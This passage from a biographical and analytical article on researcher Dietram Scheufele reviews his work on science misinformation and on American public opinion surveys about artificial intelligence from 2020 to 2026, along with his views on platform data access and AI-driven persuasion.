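In 2026 he advised communicators more directly, telling them to frame messages around their audience's values. He told the European Science-Media Hub that American conservatives increasingly talk about "energy independence" and "global competitiveness" instead of climate change, and said that both ways of talking lead to identical policies. The advice may be sensible, but it relies on emphasis framing, which in 2016 he had urged researchers to set aside.

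One objection to the whole approach is that knowledge still matters. When Nick Allum and colleagues combined surveys from many countries in 2008, they found that people who know more science tend to have somewhat more favorable attitudes toward it, although the relationship is weak. "Thoroughly discredited" fairly describes the idea that information alone will win people over, but it is too strong if it implies that information has no effect. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* is more careful, treating science literacy as one influence among several and its effect as dependent on social identity. Highly knowledgeable people from different social groups are often the most divided, which suggests that knowledge affects attitudes even when it doesn't produce agreement.

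The other objection is that several processes could explain why a survey finds a weaker link between knowledge and support among religious people. Religious people may interpret the same facts differently, which is the filter theory. They may also have learned different facts, from different news sources or from their congregations, and a short quiz would not detect this. Or support may lead to knowledge, if people who already like a technology go and read about it.

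An experiment by the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how cultural values affect views of risk, addresses part of this problem. The researchers gave balanced information about nanotechnology to participants in a study of 1,850 people. Those who read it divided according to their existing outlook on technology and risk, and did not become more favorable as a group. Because they had all read the same text, the division could not have come from differences in what they had just been told. People with a pro-technology outlook were also much more likely to be familiar with nanotechnology already. The researchers concluded that commentators who expected familiarity to make the public less worried were confusing cause and effect.

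This is better evidence for filtering than a survey can give, and it comes from outside Scheufele's group. It doesn't show which part of a person's outlook causes the filtering, because researchers can't randomly assign people a religion or a worldview.

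## Misinformation and artificial intelligence

If people interpret information through their values, a correction can fail to persuade them for the same reasons that any other fact can. From 2019, Scheufele applied this idea to misinformation, mostly with Nicole Krause, a researcher in his department. He also began surveying Americans about artificial intelligence with a larger Wisconsin team that included Brossard and Xenos, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

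### What counts as misinformation

Scheufele and Krause (2019), in *Science audiences, misinformation, and fake news*, explained why people become misinformed about science and sometimes stay that way. This depends partly on whether a person is able to spot a falsehood and wants to. But the people around them and the media they use also affect whether they ever come across a correction. For example, two people might be equally good at judging a false claim about a vaccine, but one has a friend who is a nurse, while the other follows social media accounts that all repeat the claim. The first is much more likely to hear that it is false, and a lesson in spotting fake news would do little to change that. Scheufele and Krause therefore wanted researchers to study misinformation as a problem of whole systems and to pay more attention to audiences that science communicators have traditionally neglected.

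Two years later, Scheufele, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) took a more alarmed tone in *Misinformation about science in the public sphere*. They described a "misinformation crisis" that COVID-19 had intensified, and called it a challenge to every science communicator.

By contrast, Krause, Freiling and Scheufele (2022), in *The “Infodemic” Infodemic*, doubted that researchers knew enough to tell policymakers how to fight misinformation, or even how to identify it. One reason is that many studies are lab experiments with captive audiences, which provide little evidence of whether a remedy's effects would last or whether it would work on a large scale. Suppose a warning label reduces belief in a false claim by ten percentage points in the lab. If only a fifth of social media users notice the label, and half of the effect wears off within a week, the average reduction across all users after that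 week is one point.

Their other reason is that the accuracy of a scientific claim is harder to define than many researchers admit. Scientific findings are uncertain, and politics and the media add further errors to any judgment of them. Early in the pandemic, for example, US health officials advised most people against wearing masks in March 2020 but recommended them in April. A website that removed posts contradicting official advice in March would have removed good advice.

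In his 2026 interview with the European Science-Media Hub, Scheufele said that scientists during the pandemic had to correct claims they knew to be wrong, such as the idea that drinking bleach protects against the virus, with science that might itself turn out to be wrong. He thinks they should have explained how science tests and revises its findings instead of vouching for any single finding.

Others see misinformation as a more serious and urgent threat. In 2021 the US surgeon general, Vivek Murthy, said that health misinformation had prolonged the pandemic and endangered lives. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, written for the American Psychological Association by van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), reviews research on why people believe misinformation, how it spreads and how to counter it, and makes eight recommendations to scientists,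 policymakers and health professionals.

The best reply to the 2022 paper is that some claims are not uncertain, even if others are. For example, people don't need a new framework to know that they shouldn't drink bleach. A message with a small effect on each reader can also do a lot of harm if millions of people see it. In a randomized experiment published in 2021 by Sahil Loomba and colleagues, false claims about COVID-19 vaccines reduced the share of people who definitely intended to get vaccinated by about six percentage points in both Britain and the United States.

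In 2024, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined experiments of this kind with data on what Americans had seen on Facebook. They estimated that vaccine-skeptical posts without a fact-checker's flag reduced people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged falsehoods did, mainly because far more people saw them. Many of these posts were accurate but misleading, such as news reports about a healthy doctor who died after a vaccination. The estimate is evidence that misleading posts do harm, but it also supports Krause and colleagues, because removing false claims would not have prevented most of that harm.

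The number of false posts is a poor guide to the danger they pose. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) distinguishes the amount of misinformation in a medium from the number of people exposed to it. A few posts may reach far more people than thousands of others do.

Researchers on both sides accept that the effect on behavior is uncertain. Many papers draw conclusions about behavior without measuring it. Van der Linden and colleagues also say that significant questions remain, but they think the evidence is good enough to recommend measures now. Krause and colleagues want researchers to be much clearer first about what they are fighting.

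### Early surveys on AI

For the Wisconsin team's first large survey on AI, the polling company YouGov questioned 2,700 American adults online in February and March 2020. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020) reported that 45% supported the use of AI, 22% opposed it, and the remaining third took neither side. Fewer than 15% considered themselves mostly or very informed about any aspect of AI, and on average people answered about four of nine factual questions correctly. But 69% expected AI to have unintended consequences.

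Few people had much trust in anyone to develop AI in society's interest. University scientists ranked highest, at 23%, and Congress lowest, at 8.5%. Democrats and Republicans differed more over whom to trust than over AI itself. About 79% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans had at least some trust in university scientists, while for the White House, then under Donald Trump, the figures were 27% and 68%.

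Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022), in *Whose AI?*, apparently used the same survey to divide the public into five groups:

| Group | View of AI |
|---|---|
| Negative | Risks outweigh benefits |
| Ambivalent | High risks and high benefits |
| Tepid | Slightly more benefits than risks |
| Ambiguous | Moderate risks and benefits |
| Indifferent | Low risks and low benefits |

Their method, latent class analysis, assumes that the public contains a few hidden groups, each with its own typical answers, and estimates which groups would best explain people's answers. For example, suppose there were only two groups, ambivalent and negative, of equal size. Suppose also that 80% of each group see high risks, while 80% of the ambivalent group and 10% of the negative group see high benefits. The method treats answers as independent within a group, so 64% of the ambivalent group and 8% of the negative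 group would report both high risks and high benefits. A person who reported both would therefore have an 89% chance (64 in 72) of being ambivalent.

An average would hide the difference between ambivalent and indifferent people. Both may see the same balance of risks and benefits, but an ambivalent person probably has much more to say about a proposed AI law. Bao and colleagues recommended that people who develop and govern AI seek the views of several groups, including those with little enthusiasm for it.

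In *In AI We Trust*, first published in 2023, Shiyu Yang and colleagues, including Scheufele, studied where support for AI comes from. People who trusted the organizations responsible for AI were more likely to support it. Part of this link was indirect, because they also saw more benefits and fewer risks, and people who held those views tended to support AI more.

The links between media use and trust, and between trust and support, differed between liberals and conservatives. Yang and colleagues concluded that Americans were starting to see AI "through a political lens". A survey like this can't show that trust comes before support, since people who already like AI may trust its developers for that reason. In *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”*, Li, Zheng and Xu (2025) also found that trust mattered. In their survey of 981 American adults, it predicted opinions of AI better than media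 use or knowledge did.

### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Both papers describe a public with little experience of chatbots. The team surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025, and Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, published the results the following June. Several questions were close enough to those of 2020 for a rough comparison:

| Share of respondents | Early 2020 | October 2025 |
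|---|---|---|
| Support research on AI | 53.3% | 61.2% |
| AI at least somewhat risky for society | 76.1% | 85.6% |
| AI at least somewhat beneficial for society | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| AI at least somewhat risky for them personally | 62.2% | 58.5% |
| AI at least somewhat beneficial for them personally | 59.4% | 68.5% |

People had become more likely to see both risks and benefits for society. In 2025, the two shares were 85.6% and 75.0%. These add up to 160.6%, so at least 60.6% of respondents must have seen both. The same calculation for 2020 gives at least 41.1%. This suggests that more people have mixed views, although the 2020 question was about "democratic society" and the team used a different polling company for each survey.

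In 2020, younger adults were more likely than older adults to support AI, but by 2025 those aged 18 to 25 were the most worried. About 57% of them considered AI very risky for society, compared with 44% of people aged 65 or over. The younger group was also the least willing to have the government or industry fund AI research.

In the same survey, 53% said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, and only 22% agreed that generative AI can make the right decisions without human supervision. Yet about 65% agreed that such systems should be "held responsible" for the consequences of their decisions.

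Other polls show more negative views of AI. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five polls that recruited people at random. In the Pew Research Center's poll of June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. Concerned people outnumbered excited people by more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

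The Wisconsin results don't necessarily contradict this. A person can want more AI research and still dislike the growing use of AI in daily life, which is what Pew asks about. Pew also asks people to weigh excitement against concern, while the Wisconsin team asked about risks and benefits separately. The samples may explain part of the difference. The team used panels that people volunteer to join, and Roser left out such polls because they can be very biased.

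Politics has divided opinion less than Yang and colleagues' conclusion might suggest. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared Americans' views of AI science, climate science and science in general. Their scale has 13 items, such as whether scientists are trustworthy and whether their work has unintended consequences, and each of the surveys had more than 1,500 respondents. AI scientists got the worst ratings, especially on unintended consequences, but liberals and conservatives were much closer on AI than on the other two:

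| | Climate science, 2023 | Science in general, 2025 | AI science, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between liberals and conservatives (five-point scale) | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Share of variation that ideology explains | 31% | 17% | 2% |

The gap on AI had shrunk from 0.48 a year earlier. Both findings could still be right, because trust may matter more to one side's opinions than to the other's even if their average opinions are similar.

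Partisan differences on AI depend on the question. In October 2025, 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported federal funding for AI research. By June 2026, however, 56% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in Pew's poll, compared with 49% of Republicans. These gaps are small next to the one on climate science, and neither party is consistently more pro-AI.

### What the polls can tell policymakers

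*Societal guardrails for AI?* (Eom, Newman and colleagues, 2024), a review by the Wisconsin team, covered fifteen US surveys from the previous four years. Americans disagreed about the uses of AI but generally wanted more regulation and government oversight. They welcomed some applications, such as screening for skin cancer, but most wanted developers and officials to deal with problems like racial bias before AI was widely used.

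The review is less useful to policymakers for predicting how opinion will change as AI does, and it recommends continued monitoring of public sentiment. Schiff, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, also pointed to a lack of longitudinal research. Polls often use different questions, which makes it hard to know whether different results reflect a change in opinion or a change in the questions.

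The demand for regulation has lasted. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, found that experts were far more enthusiastic about AI than the public, but both groups worried about too little regulation. In October 2026, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans held that view.

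In early 2026, the policy group Fathom surveyed 2,036 people about what they would give up for AI regulation. *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (Axios, 2026) reported the results. Respondents rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then reconsidered them alongside trade-offs such as legal liability for companies or higher costs for taxpayers. According to Fathom, child safety, corporate accountability and verifiable standards remained the top priorities in both parties even then, although Axios emphasized people's resistance to some of the trade-offs.

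Scheufele wants values to have a larger place in such debates. A 2025 press release about another paper he co-wrote, *For effective science communication, ‘just the facts’ isn’t good enough* (2025), describes a "collaboration model" in which scientists invite public discussion that includes people's morals and values. The public may want a little less emphasis on values than he does, since respondents in the October 2025 survey thought that 57% of the debate on AI policy should focus on science and 42% on the public's values.

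### Platforms and language models

Researchers also need to know what information people see, but companies control most of that data. In *Our changing information ecosystem for science and why it matters* (2025), Krause, Freiling and Scheufele argue that scientific organizations have struggled to adapt to new media partly because social media companies keep researchers from producing reliable evidence.

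Researchers can often request posts that contain a certain keyword, but the platform may have filtered the data in ways they can't see. If a platform selects the posts for a study of misinformation, its definition of misinformation affects the result. Joint projects with companies can give researchers fuller data, but they also give the company a say in research about itself. In the University of Utah's *‘The elephant in the room’ for science communication*, Freiling said that nobody would accept such conflicts of interest in research on drugs or tobacco.

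The three want access to companies' data, with researchers keeping control of central tasks such as defining what to study. They also call for studies that follow information across platforms, since people use more than one. They want researchers to move quickly but also to solve ethical problems such as informed consent, and these demands are in some tension. A scholar can hardly ask millions of users for permission, and users who know they are being watched may behave differently. The paper is more convincing about what is wrong with the data than about how to make companies share it. Legislation is one possibility, and the European Union's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers legal access to some of the data.

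Scheufele also co-wrote *Factuality challenges in the era of large language models and opportunities for fact-checking*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024, with 17 others. It warns that language models make false statements that sound natural, and that people can use the models to produce convincing falsehoods and fake profiles in large numbers. The authors recommend combining technical work, regulation and public education about AI. They are listed alphabetically, so the order does not show what Scheufele contributed.

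### Public statements and work for DeepMind

Scheufele lists DeepMind, Google's AI company, among his consulting clients on his website, without saying when he worked for it or on what. The European Science-Media Hub also mentions this work in its biography of him, but not in its 2026 interview with him.

In that interview he warned that AI is narrowing the scope of research. By his account, researchers who took up AI early have triple the chance of publication and five times the chance of citation, though much of their work does not build on earlier science. His figures resemble those in a *Nature* study by Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026), which found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations. The study measured how many papers scientists publish, not their chance of being published, and part of the difference may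 arise because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. The study also found that AI narrows the range of topics scientists study, which supports his main point.

He also told the European Science-Media Hub that peer-reviewed conference papers from leading universities contain AI hallucinations, which reviewers probably missed because they used AI themselves. He said later models learn from those papers, compounding the errors. This could happen, but he gave no evidence of how often it does, and developers can filter their training data.

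His strongest warning was about persuasion. AI can adapt a message to each reader in real time, which he considers useful in emergencies but dangerous when advertisers and political campaigns use it. He said that it would turn an already serious manipulation problem up "to 15 on a 10-point scale". The experimental evidence is mixed. In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that political messages from GPT-4 were persuasive, but that tailoring them to the reader made no clear difference. In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more persuasive in online debates when it had personal information about its opponent. By the standard Scheufele and his co-authors set in 2022, neither experiment is strong evidence of how such messages affect people outside a study.

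Scheufele doesn't expect markets to solve the problem, and he thinks it is unrealistic to ask parents to protect their children from platforms that exploit psychological weaknesses. He said that nobody told Garry Kasparov to learn to play better after the computer Deep Blue beat him at chess. Scheufele called meaningful regulation "the only credible path" but did not say what it should require. His comments on AI in the interview covered research, information and manipulation, but not AI alignment or catastrophic risk.
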